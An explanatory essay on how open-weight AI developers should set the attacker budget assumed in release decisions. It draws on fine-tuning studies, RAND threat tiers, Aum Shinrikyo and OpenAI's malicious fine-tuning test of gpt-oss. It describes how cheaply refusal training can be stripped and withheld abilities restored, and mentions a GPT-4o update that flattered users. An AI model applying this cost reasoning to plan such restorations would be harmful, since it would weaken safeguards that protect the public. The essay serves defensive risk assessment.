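# Choosing the attacker budget assumed in open-weight release decisions

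## What is an attacker budget, and why does an open-weight release need one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers use their models only through an online service they control. Others publish the weights, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and, for some of its models, OpenAI.

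Before publishing a model's weights, a developer may suppress or remove abilities it considers dangerous, such as detailed help with biological weapons. Someone with enough money, data and skill can restore those abilities by training the model further (fine-tuning). A developer that calls a release safe is therefore assuming a limit on the money, data and skill an attacker will have, and this limit is called the attacker budget.

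### What a developer gives up at release

A company that hosts its own model can filter questions and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. None of these safeguards works once the weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that a developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but a user who runs the model on their own machine can trivially switch it off. Monitoring fails because the developer never sees the traffic. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, and the user can change the weights too.

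The developer also cannot reverse an open-weight release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a private model later but cannot close a public one. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights it published in August 2025. Users were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

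Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a system for generating long stretches of synthetic speech, on 25 August 2025 and tried to withdraw it eleven days later. According to the project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the code because people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Volunteers now maintain a fork of *VibeVoice*, which they say is meant to preserve the codebase after the official removal, and users have re-uploaded *VibeVoice* to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

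### Willingness, knowledge and components

Developers withhold capabilities in different ways, and the way they choose affects what an attacker has to supply.

The most common safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful tasks it is able to do. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of harmful requests, then tested how well the refusals would last. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained the model further, rewarding compliance. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. Undoing refusal training this way takes little new information, because the model already knows how to do the tasks.

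A developer can instead withhold knowledge by keeping the relevant text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The resulting models knew much less about the filtered topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on other topics. An attacker now has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. However, the filtered models could still use such information when someone supplied it in context, for instance through a search tool.

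The last option is to leave out a component, but the released weights may still contain most of it. Meta (2024) had built Chameleon to read and produce both text and images, but in June 2024 it released versions that produced only text, and said that it was not releasing the image generation model. Within weeks, another team had restored image generation. *ANOLE* (2024) reports fine-tuning fewer than 40 million of the model's parameters on 5,859 images, which took around half an hour on eight A100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor (GPU), or about four GPU-hours. It took so little compute partly because Chameleon's original training had included images throughout, so the released weights probably still held most of what image generation needs.

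### The four parts of a budget

The Anole figures give an upper bound on a restoration cost, which is the least compute, data, expertise and time someone needs to restore a given withheld capability. A more skilful team might have managed with less. An attacker budget is the amount of these four resources that a release decision assumes an attacker will have available, so it is an assumption about people rather than a fact about the model. The attacker here is whoever restores the capability, even if someone else later misuses it.

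A sum of money cannot adequately represent the four parts of the budget. Money can rent processors and hire engineers, but more of one part cannot always make up for a shortage of another. Researchers have measured the trade-off between data and compute fairly carefully, and their results show why.

An attacker with little relevant text but a great deal of computing power can make up for some of the missing text by training on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that a model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), had an error on unseen text only 0.5% higher than a model trained for a single pass over four times as much distinct text, 178 billion tokens. Additional passes kept helping up to around 16, after which the gains fell off extremely fast.

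*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) sets out the arithmetic behind this pattern. Each pass over the same text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, so the k-th pass has value (1 − δ)^(k−1), where δ is the share lost each time. With U₀ tokens of distinct text, k passes are worth

U₀ × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(k−1)] = U₀ × [1 − (1 − δ)^k] / δ

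fresh tokens. As k grows, this approaches U₀/δ and never exceeds it. If δ were 0.05, a million tokens could do the work of at most twenty million, however many processors the attacker owned. The real ceiling may be lower, since extra passes can also do damage: *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that they eventually add almost nothing, or make the model worse because it starts to memorise its examples. These results come from training models from scratch, and the exact rates need not carry over to fine-tuning, but an attacker who is short of text faces the same kind of limit.

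Expertise is at least as hard to replace. Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of their biology datasets took more knowledge than a novice is likely to have. They also tried using more compute to answer questions, generating many independent answers and taking the most common one, but scores on two biology tests did not improve. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a paper on defences, treats attackers' control over their training settings as realistic, but someone still has to know which settings to try. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, separates technical sophistication from subject knowledge. That seems right, since an excellent machine-learning engineer may be unable to tell a good virology dataset from a bad one.

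Time and compute can substitute for each other more easily, within limits. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of H100 processor time to train gpt-oss-120b. Someone with eight H100s would need about thirty years to match that, even if the training could run on so few.

Some substitutions do work, which complicates any estimate. Wallace and colleagues lacked enough examples of faulty laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model insert errors into existing ones. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for training data limits attackers.

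### The release rule

These pieces fit into a simple rule. Let m stand for any way of modifying the released model, c(m) for what it costs, and D(m) for how dangerous the modified model is on whatever test the developer has chosen. Then define

U(B) = the largest D(m) among all modifications with c(m) ≤ B.

In words, U(B) is the highest dangerous capability that anyone can reach with budget B. Leaving the model alone counts as a modification that costs nothing, so U(0) is the capability of the model as released. U never falls as B rises, because a richer attacker can always leave money unspent. The developer picks a limit K and publishes the weights only if

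U(B) ≤ K.

The choice of B can by itself decide whether a developer may publish a model. In an invented example, a model scores 30 on a test of dangerous capability, the best fine-tuning that $1,000 can buy raises the score to 45, and the best that $1 million can buy raises it to 70. If the developer has set the limit K at 60, it may publish the model if it assumes an attacker with $1,000, but not if it assumes one with $1 million.

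There are two ways to check the rule. One is to fix B, spend it as effectively as possible on making the model dangerous, and compare the result with K. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss. Their budget included advanced technical skill, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar amount of computing time. Their K was OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

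The other way is to fix K and look for the cheapest modification that takes the model past it, at a cost of C(K). The developer publishes only if C(K) is greater than B. The two checks always agree, because the cheapest modification that takes the model past K costs more than B if and only if no modification within B does so.

Researchers who build defences mostly work in this second way, and they usually measure the attacker's effort in training steps, each a small update to the weights. *Representation Noising* (2024) defines the aim of a defence as maximising the minimum number of steps a successful attack needs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines recovery time as the fewest updates any attack in a specified family needs to reach a set level of performance.

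The equivalence is simple when an attack's requirements can be expressed as a single number. When they have four parts, attacks can't always be ranked, because one may need more data but less compute than another. C(K) then becomes a boundary made up of many combinations of the four. The release passes only if, for every attack that would exceed K, the assumed attacker has too little of at least one thing the attack requires.

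A more serious difficulty is that U(B) and C(K) both refer to the best possible attack, but testers see only the attacks they try. A team that misses the best attack will report too low a capability for a fixed B, or too high a cost for a fixed K. Either error makes the release look safer than it is. Rosati and colleagues argue that this has already happened with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. In their runs, a cheap improvement to the attack let a filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions after the same number of updates. The filtered model still trailed on new questions, at 54% against 60%.

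### Why the budget must be finite

No developer can guarantee that attackers will be unable to restore the capability however much they spend, so even a cautious developer has to choose B. Casper and colleagues write, "With enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone". They conclude that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

A safeguard inside a model consists of particular weight values, and an attacker who has the weights can overwrite all of them. At the extreme, the attacker can discard the released weights and train a new model, as OpenAI did with its 2.1 million processor-hours. With an unlimited budget, U(B) would therefore be the same whether the developer released a frontier system, a toy model or nothing. The rule would then give the same answer for every model and could not guide release decisions.

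Even the "strong" resistance defined in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) assumes a finite attacker budget, though a large one. Resistance is weak if an attack needs more than the attacker's budget allows, and strong if harmfulness never passes the defender's threshold however many steps the attacker takes. The paper suggests that cryptographic locks on the weights might achieve strong resistance. But it considers only supervised fine-tuning of the released model, and it explicitly excludes attackers with the budget to train a model from scratch, leaving them to controls on computing power.

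The cost of training a comparable model from scratch is a natural upper limit for B. An attacker who can afford that could manage without the published weights, though the weights may still save them money and months of work. Wallace and colleagues likewise assume an adversary who cannot afford to train such a model.

The lowest budget is zero, and developers have often assumed it without saying so. Wallace and colleagues observe that recent open-weight releases estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which measures only the unmodified model. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

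Zero is plainly too low, and the compute needed to train a new model is about the highest useful value of B, which leaves a range from nothing to millions of processor-hours. A claim that a model is safe to release could refer to any point in that range unless it states a budget. Even careful developers can leave the budget unstated. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing a "reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could "feasibly" modify the model, but doesn't quantify either term. Tse and colleagues would judge a model by what a "well-resourced actor" can extract from it, without specifying that actor's budget. Zhang finds that assumptions about attackers are routinely implicit or inconsistent, and proposes that developers write them down before running any tests, much as medical researchers register the analysis plan for a trial. A developer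 that has done this cannot switch to a weaker attacker after seeing the results.

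## Who might restore a withheld capability, and what can each afford?

Tse and colleagues sort the people who could exploit an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't modify the weights, but rely on published jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single server and publicly available software for fine-tuning and editing models. Professional teams can retrain all of a model's weights and build systems around it that carry out long tasks. Well-resourced actors have technical expertise, proprietary data, and money and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

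Tse and colleagues put no dollar figures on the tiers, but the price of renting a single server gives a rough idea of the cost. A server usually holds up to eight GPUs. Running all eight takes about 400 GPU-hours for a weekend and about 5,800 for a month. At an assumed round price of $2 an hour to rent an H100, the weekend costs about $800 and the month about $11,500.

A skilled developer can do more with one server by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Tse and colleagues list among that developer's tools. Much of a language model consists of large square tables of numbers, each with d rows and d columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all d² numbers in a table. LoRA freezes the table and learns a correction to it, formed by multiplying a d × r table by an r × d table, where r is small. The correction has only 2dr numbers to learn. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers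 per table instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%, so training needs much less memory.

Even when frozen, the largest open-weight models may not fit on the server. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning those models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the danger of their misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

### RAND's five levels

For dollar figures, the best-known scale comes from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, defines five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), each covering a single operation:

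| Level | People | Time | Maximum budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, company insiders |
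| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reproduced these definitions without changing the figures.

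The levels describe people trying to steal weights that a company keeps secret. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because guarding particular copies of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. Much of the difference between levels therefore matters little for restoring a capability. An OC4 attacker can intercept communications and has legal protection from a government, but neither helps much with fine-tuning a model. RAND puts company insiders in OC3 because they have access to sensitive systems, which is no help when the weights are public. The people RAND counts are mostly security professionals and intelligence officers, who may never have trained a model.

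The OC levels still give a rough idea of how much each kind of group might spend on one project, though matching them to the tiers is a matter of judgement. A skilled developer with one server looks like OC1 or OC2, depending on how long the server runs. A professional team is closest to OC3, and well-resourced actors cover OC4 and OC5. OpenAI's seven-figure budget for testing gpt-oss falls between OC3 and OC4.

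How much compute these budgets buy also depends on whether they have to cover staff pay. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 each. If that includes their pay, there may be almost nothing left for processors. If their pay comes from elsewhere, $10 million buys 5 million H100-hours at the assumed price, more than twice the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. An OC4 attacker could then afford the computing to train a comparable model, which is the natural upper limit on an attacker budget. An OC3 attacker's $1 million would buy about a quarter of that computing. Neither estimate includes the cost of data or failed runs.

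The limit is much higher for bigger models. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Only OC5's budget covers those amounts. So $10 million could be more than the cost of replacing one published model but a small fraction of the cost of replacing another.

### Hobbyists

Removing a model's refusals can cost very little. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites the 2023 experiment *BadLlama*, which removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and kept the model's performance. This cost less than $200, which everyone on RAND's scale could afford.

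That $200 made the model comply with requests but did not add knowledge it lacked, and pooling money would only partly help a group add that knowledge. Two hundred people giving $50 each would have $10,000, as much as RAND assumes a professional hacker can spend. They could rent a server for several weeks, but the group still might not include a microbiologist.

Hobbyists do have numbers on their side. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and n people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

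1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is over 99%. RAND similarly notes that its break-in scores give the chance that a single operation succeeds, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if many groups try. One success may be all that matters, because whoever restores a capability can share the restored model.

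The formula assumes that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. That's plausible when hobbyists try different settings to undo refusal training, but much less so when the developer has filtered a body of knowledge out of the training data, since 500 people who all lack the same dataset will tend to fail together. A large hobbyist community is therefore a bigger threat to refusal training than to data filtering.

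Expertise is the first limit for ordinary users, who don't modify weights at all. For skilled developers, the first limit depends on the safeguard and the model. If the safeguard is refusal training and the model fits on their server, they may already have everything they need to remove it. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the first limit is data, and if the model is too large for one server, it is compute.

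### Criminal groups

RAND's $1 million for OC3 is a limit on one operation, so we can infer little from it about what a criminal group earns. Ransomware groups, which lock victims' computers and demand payment, might spend more than that on a model if they expected to earn it back, or they might spend nothing. NTIA suggested that hackers may not want to spend time and money using open models to update techniques they already have. But NTIA was judging the much weaker models of 2024, and the incentive to invest grows as models improve.

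Criminal groups do have one advantage that a dollar budget doesn't measure. NTIA thought fine-tuning for cyber operations could be especially useful to attackers who work regularly enough to have rich training data and places to experiment. A group that has been breaking into companies for years has records of what worked, which a newcomer with the same amount of money would have to collect or buy.

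According to RAND, states and other persistent attackers build tools once and use them many times, so estimating the cost of an attack from start to finish, as analysts often do, overstates what another attack would cost them. For instance, an analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over someone's Chrome browser, but an attacker who already has one can use it again for far less.

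The cost of restoring a capability also depends on what the attacker already has. The release rule would therefore be more accurate if it replaced c(m), a single cost of a modification for everyone, with cₐ(m), the cost to a particular attacker a of only what that attacker doesn't already have. In an invented example, suppose a cyber restoration needs a dataset and test machines worth $900,000 and a training run costing $100,000. A newcomer needs $1 million, while an established group that already has the dataset and machines needs only $100,000. A developer that assumed a budget of $500,000 would judge the model safe from the newcomer, but the established group could restore the capability within that budget.

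A criminal group like the one RAND describes would probably be limited first by its machine-learning expertise, because ten experienced intruders may include nobody who has trained a large model. The professional teams that Tse and colleagues describe have that skill by definition. In cyber operations, such a team would more likely run short of compute, particularly with the largest models.

### Aum Shinrikyo

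The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest evidence that money is a poor substitute for skill. It tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s and released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state.

The cult had plenty of money and members, but very few of the members did the important work. According to Bleek, it had millions of dollars for its unconventional weapons and was willing to spend them. It controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had around 10,000 members there by 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that most of the officials and experts Senate staff interviewed put worldwide membership between 40,000 and 60,000.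 Bleek reports that about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for.

Between 1990 and 1993, with a break in the middle, the cult made and released large amounts of material that it believed would kill. As far as anyone can tell, the material harmed nobody. A single effort produced, by one estimate, 450 metric tons of liquid, which had no toxic effect on mice. A cult member reportedly fell into a tank of it and showed no signs of illness.

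Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a harmful organism. He also expects that it would have failed at later stages if it had. The head of the programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but he wasn't a microbiologist. He lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria, meaning skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study based on interviews with cult members, said when he presented it, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

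Secrecy also limited what the cult's money could buy. Bleek reports that the cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because its leaders feared investigators could trace a purchase after an attack. Someone who needs specialist data or advice to restore a withheld capability could have the same trouble, since the people best able to provide it are also the most likely to ask what it's for.

The cult's organisation was another handicap, and one that an analyst counting only its money and members would have missed. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* argues that cults may be especially bad at this kind of work because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere discourages sound scientific judgement.

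The chemical programme did kill people. Danzig thought chemistry was more forgiving, since someone with the right training can follow a recipe. But Chevrier points out in *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* that the sarin used on the subway was diluted, of poor quality and badly dispersed, which helped limit the number of deaths. The cult may have spent heavily to get even that far. Crime Library's *False Prophet* says the building that housed the sarin plant cost $10 million, though a popular true-crime site is a weak source for that figure.

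RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organisations in its OC3 category, which assumes ten people, several months and up to $1 million. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed even though the group matched or exceeded all three figures. It had about a dozen people at the centre of its weapons work, about three years for the biological programme alone, and millions of dollars.

Aum had no AI model to restore, so these were the costs of misuse, mostly of physical production. A group with the same wealth today could rent plenty of processors, but choosing good biological training data would require specialist judgement of the kind Aum lacked. The group might instead use a model that someone else had restored. We can't tell from Aum's history how far such a model could make up for missing laboratory experience.

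The cult's failure is also only one unusual case, so it offers limited reassurance about other groups. Bleek blames the failure as much on the cult's bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be more competent. He counts only one other known non-state attempt to make and spread this type of weapon, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to a single scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If the FBI was right, one person with the right expertise made and spread such a weapon, which the cult failed to do despite having millions of dollars.

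### States

Money hardly limits states. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year, a range RAND takes from a 2015 BBC report about a defector's warnings.

Those figures are annual totals for whole programmes, while the OC levels describe single operations, but the two are roughly consistent. RAND thinks the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion, less than a third of the US budget. North Korea's alleged budget would pay for 40 to 80. A $5 million restoration would use about 0.14% of the US budget and about 1% of North Korea's.

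The upper end of the scale is also the least certain. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less closely about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do.

Biological weapons programmes show that governments also have the advantage of patience. Iraq had a covert programme from 1974, and UN inspectors corroborated in 1995 that it had produced and stockpiled large quantities of biological agents between 1988 and 1991. A government can pay specialists to work on a problem for a decade or more, whereas Aum kept switching projects and changing its plans.

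Time is probably a state's main constraint, if it has one. A government with resources comparable to a developer's could eventually train a similar model, but it can download the published one today. It may have little reason to restore a withheld capability in a field where it already employs experts.

### Why the likely attacker differs between biology and cyber operations

Ranking attackers by how much they stand to gain from restoring a withheld capability gives a different order from ranking them by wealth, which would put states first for every capability.

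A state that wants biological weapons can employ its own scientists, so a restored model may add fairly little to what it can already do. Criminal groups have no obvious way to make money from an epidemic. That leaves small groups and individuals who want mass casualties, as Aum did. They have the most to gain from expert help but are the least likely to have the expertise to restore the withheld capability. NTIA also notes that knowing how to design a biological or chemical weapon may not be the highest barrier, since producing one also takes equipment and skill.

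Cyber operations are different because criminals can profit from them and states already use them routinely. Both have operators, past data and systems to practise on, so restoring a withheld capability would extend work they already do. They also learn faster from failure, because an intruder can usually see within minutes whether an attack on a test machine worked, while Aum made ineffective material for years. The knowledge needed is also largely digital, so it is easier to collect and turn into training data.

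This division has exceptions. A trained biologist acting alone would need far less help than Aum did, and a lone hacker could benefit from a restored cyber model. Still, a developer worried about biology should ask mainly about data and specialist knowledge, because the most likely attackers lack both. For cyber operations, the developer should assume that the attacker already has much of the data and look harder at compute and machine-learning skill.

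The table below applies this to the four tiers. S marks a description from Tse and colleagues, and E marks an estimate. The money estimates use RAND's limits for theft, and the compute estimates assume $2 per H100-hour with the whole budget spent on processors.

| Tier | Money | Compute | Data | Expertise | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Up to $1,000 (E) | Enough to run a model that someone else has prepared (E) | None of their own (E) | Ready-made tools and published jailbreaks, with no changes to weights (S) | Expertise (E) |
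| Skilled developers | $1,000 to $10,000 (E) | One server (S), for about 500 to 5,000 processor-hours (E) | Public datasets (E) | LoRA, fine-tuning and model editing with public tools (S) | Data if knowledge is missing; compute for the largest models (E) |
| Professional teams | Up to $1 million (E) | Up to 500,000 processor-hours (E) | Often their own in cyber operations, little in biology (E) | Full fine-tuning, model editing and agent engineering (S) | Specialist knowledge and data in biology; compute in cyber operations (E) |
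| Well-resourced actors | Comparable to a developer's (S), or $10 million to $1 billion (E) | Comparable to a developer's (S) | Proprietary (S) | Strong technical expertise (S) | Time (E) |

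## What did OpenAI's seven-figure test of gpt-oss assume and find?

In August 2025, alongside gpt-oss, OpenAI published a study in which its own researchers played the attacker. In their method, malicious fine-tuning (MFT), a developer trains a private copy of a model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the model, and measures the result. The study, by Wallace and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They describe their attacker's resources more fully than other developers have.

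### The assumed attacker

Besides the seven-figure computing budget and the ability to collect specialist data, the attacker in the study has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and knows machine learning well. They can train the published model substantially further, but they lack both the expertise and the computing power to train an equally good one from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues give seven figures as an example of a high budget, which could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the processor time for training gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million. An attacker near the top of the range could therefore pay for the processor time to train a comparable model, and only a lack of expertise, data or money for failed runs would prevent it.

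Wallace and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's time. They don't report what their runs cost, or what scores a tenth of the money would have produced. The study therefore estimates the release rule's U(B) for one large B, and gives little evidence about what an attacker could do with $10,000. When outside reviewers asked about attackers with few resources, OpenAI clarified its assumptions and, according to its model card, flagged cost estimates for follow-up.

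The simulated attacker also had advantages that a real attacker would struggle to buy. Wallace and colleagues trained the model with the in-house software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and some of their datasets were private.

### What OpenAI trained the model to do

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b but didn't tune the smaller gpt-oss-20b. After removing nearly all of the model's refusals, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber operations. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

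For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while working on a problem, because it had previously found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. The training material combined public question sets, OpenAI's own biology data and browsing tasks from its Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team built extra data for that skill.

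For cyber operations, Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a competitor exploits deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The training set included high-school and collegiate challenges and some with no stated level. They kept the professional challenges for the final test. The model had a command line with standard security tools and a web browser, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions.

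OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It also used its own hosted model o3 as a comparison, having judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking the model.

### Biology: close to o3, mostly below it

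The four main biology tests compare models with people who hold relevant PhDs or similar expertise.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about things known mainly to people in the field | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, close to o3 |
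| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Median 42%; a higher baseline of 54% | Below both expert scores and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3 |

In the paper, the fine-tuned model scores one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge and below it on the other three tests. In OpenAI's model card, o3 scores higher on all four. The two evaluations used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy, and a one-point lead means little when the uncertainty on some of the tests is several points.

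SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual attempts to draw out dangerous help, SecureBio rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it always refused, so removing refusals exposed knowledge it already had. Hobbyists can often remove refusals cheaply, and attaching a search tool to a model doesn't take a seven-figure budget, although training the model to use it well may be expensive. An attacker with much less money might therefore get a good part of the same improvement, but the study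 included no low-budget run to measure how much.

### Cyber operations: little improvement

Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) barely changed the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional capture-the-flag challenges rose by less than the margin of error and, according to the model card, was 3 percentage points below o3's. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

The two changes that helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding browsing, helped little on the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, guessing answers and giving up too early on promising approaches, not from a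 lack of security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and had it generate several possible next actions and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. It rated four of them easy and one medium. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, while the model card says that none did. A score of zero shows that a model can't yet finish these exercises alone, but not whether fine-tuning brought it any closer.

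An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted the percentage of professional challenges solved within k attempts to

pass@k = 100 × [1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)],

where p is the inferred chance that one attempt succeeds and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reasons. If α is 1, this is the earlier formula for n hobbyists working independently, expressed as a percentage. A smaller α makes each repeat worth less. With an invented α of 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. Their fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. They call this a naive estimate, and it does depend heavily on the shape of the assumed curve.

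Making 367 attempts would be fairly inexpensive. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, so if each attempt took an hour on one H100, all 367 would cost about $730 at the assumed price. Wallace and colleagues accept that this many attempts may be practical for well-resourced attackers who can work privately, for instance by searching open-source code for flaws. They think it would probably deter someone trying to remain unnoticed on a live system, a difference that a dollar budget doesn't capture.

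### From test scores to a release decision

According to the model card, OpenAI used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber operations. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High even after strong fine-tuning. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and OpenAI decided that it would not.

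Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, although they left the final judgement to a broader process that also considers threat models and safeguards. In the 2026 abstract, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is limited.

The argument on the first question is that the fine-tuned model is at most about as capable as o3, and o3 is below High, so the fine-tuned model is too. This is fairly convincing for cyber operations because OpenAI judged o3 to be well below the threshold. Even a considerably better attack than the ones OpenAI tried might not have closed the gap.

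The margin was much smaller in biology. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method before release and described o3 as close to High, noting that it had beaten the expert baselines on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025. If o3 was just under High and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3, an attack that OpenAI missed could have reached High without being much better than the ones it tried.

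Much therefore depended on the model's weakness at debugging laboratory protocols. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a safety signal the other tests did not, and added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the models could not have seen online. That was a sensible response. The fine-tuned model fell short of the experts on both tests.

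However, outsiders cannot check exactly where OpenAI set the threshold for High capability. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it chose them or how it registered them. In the notation of the release rule, OpenAI published a version of B but not K, so outsiders cannot confirm that U(B) ≤ K.

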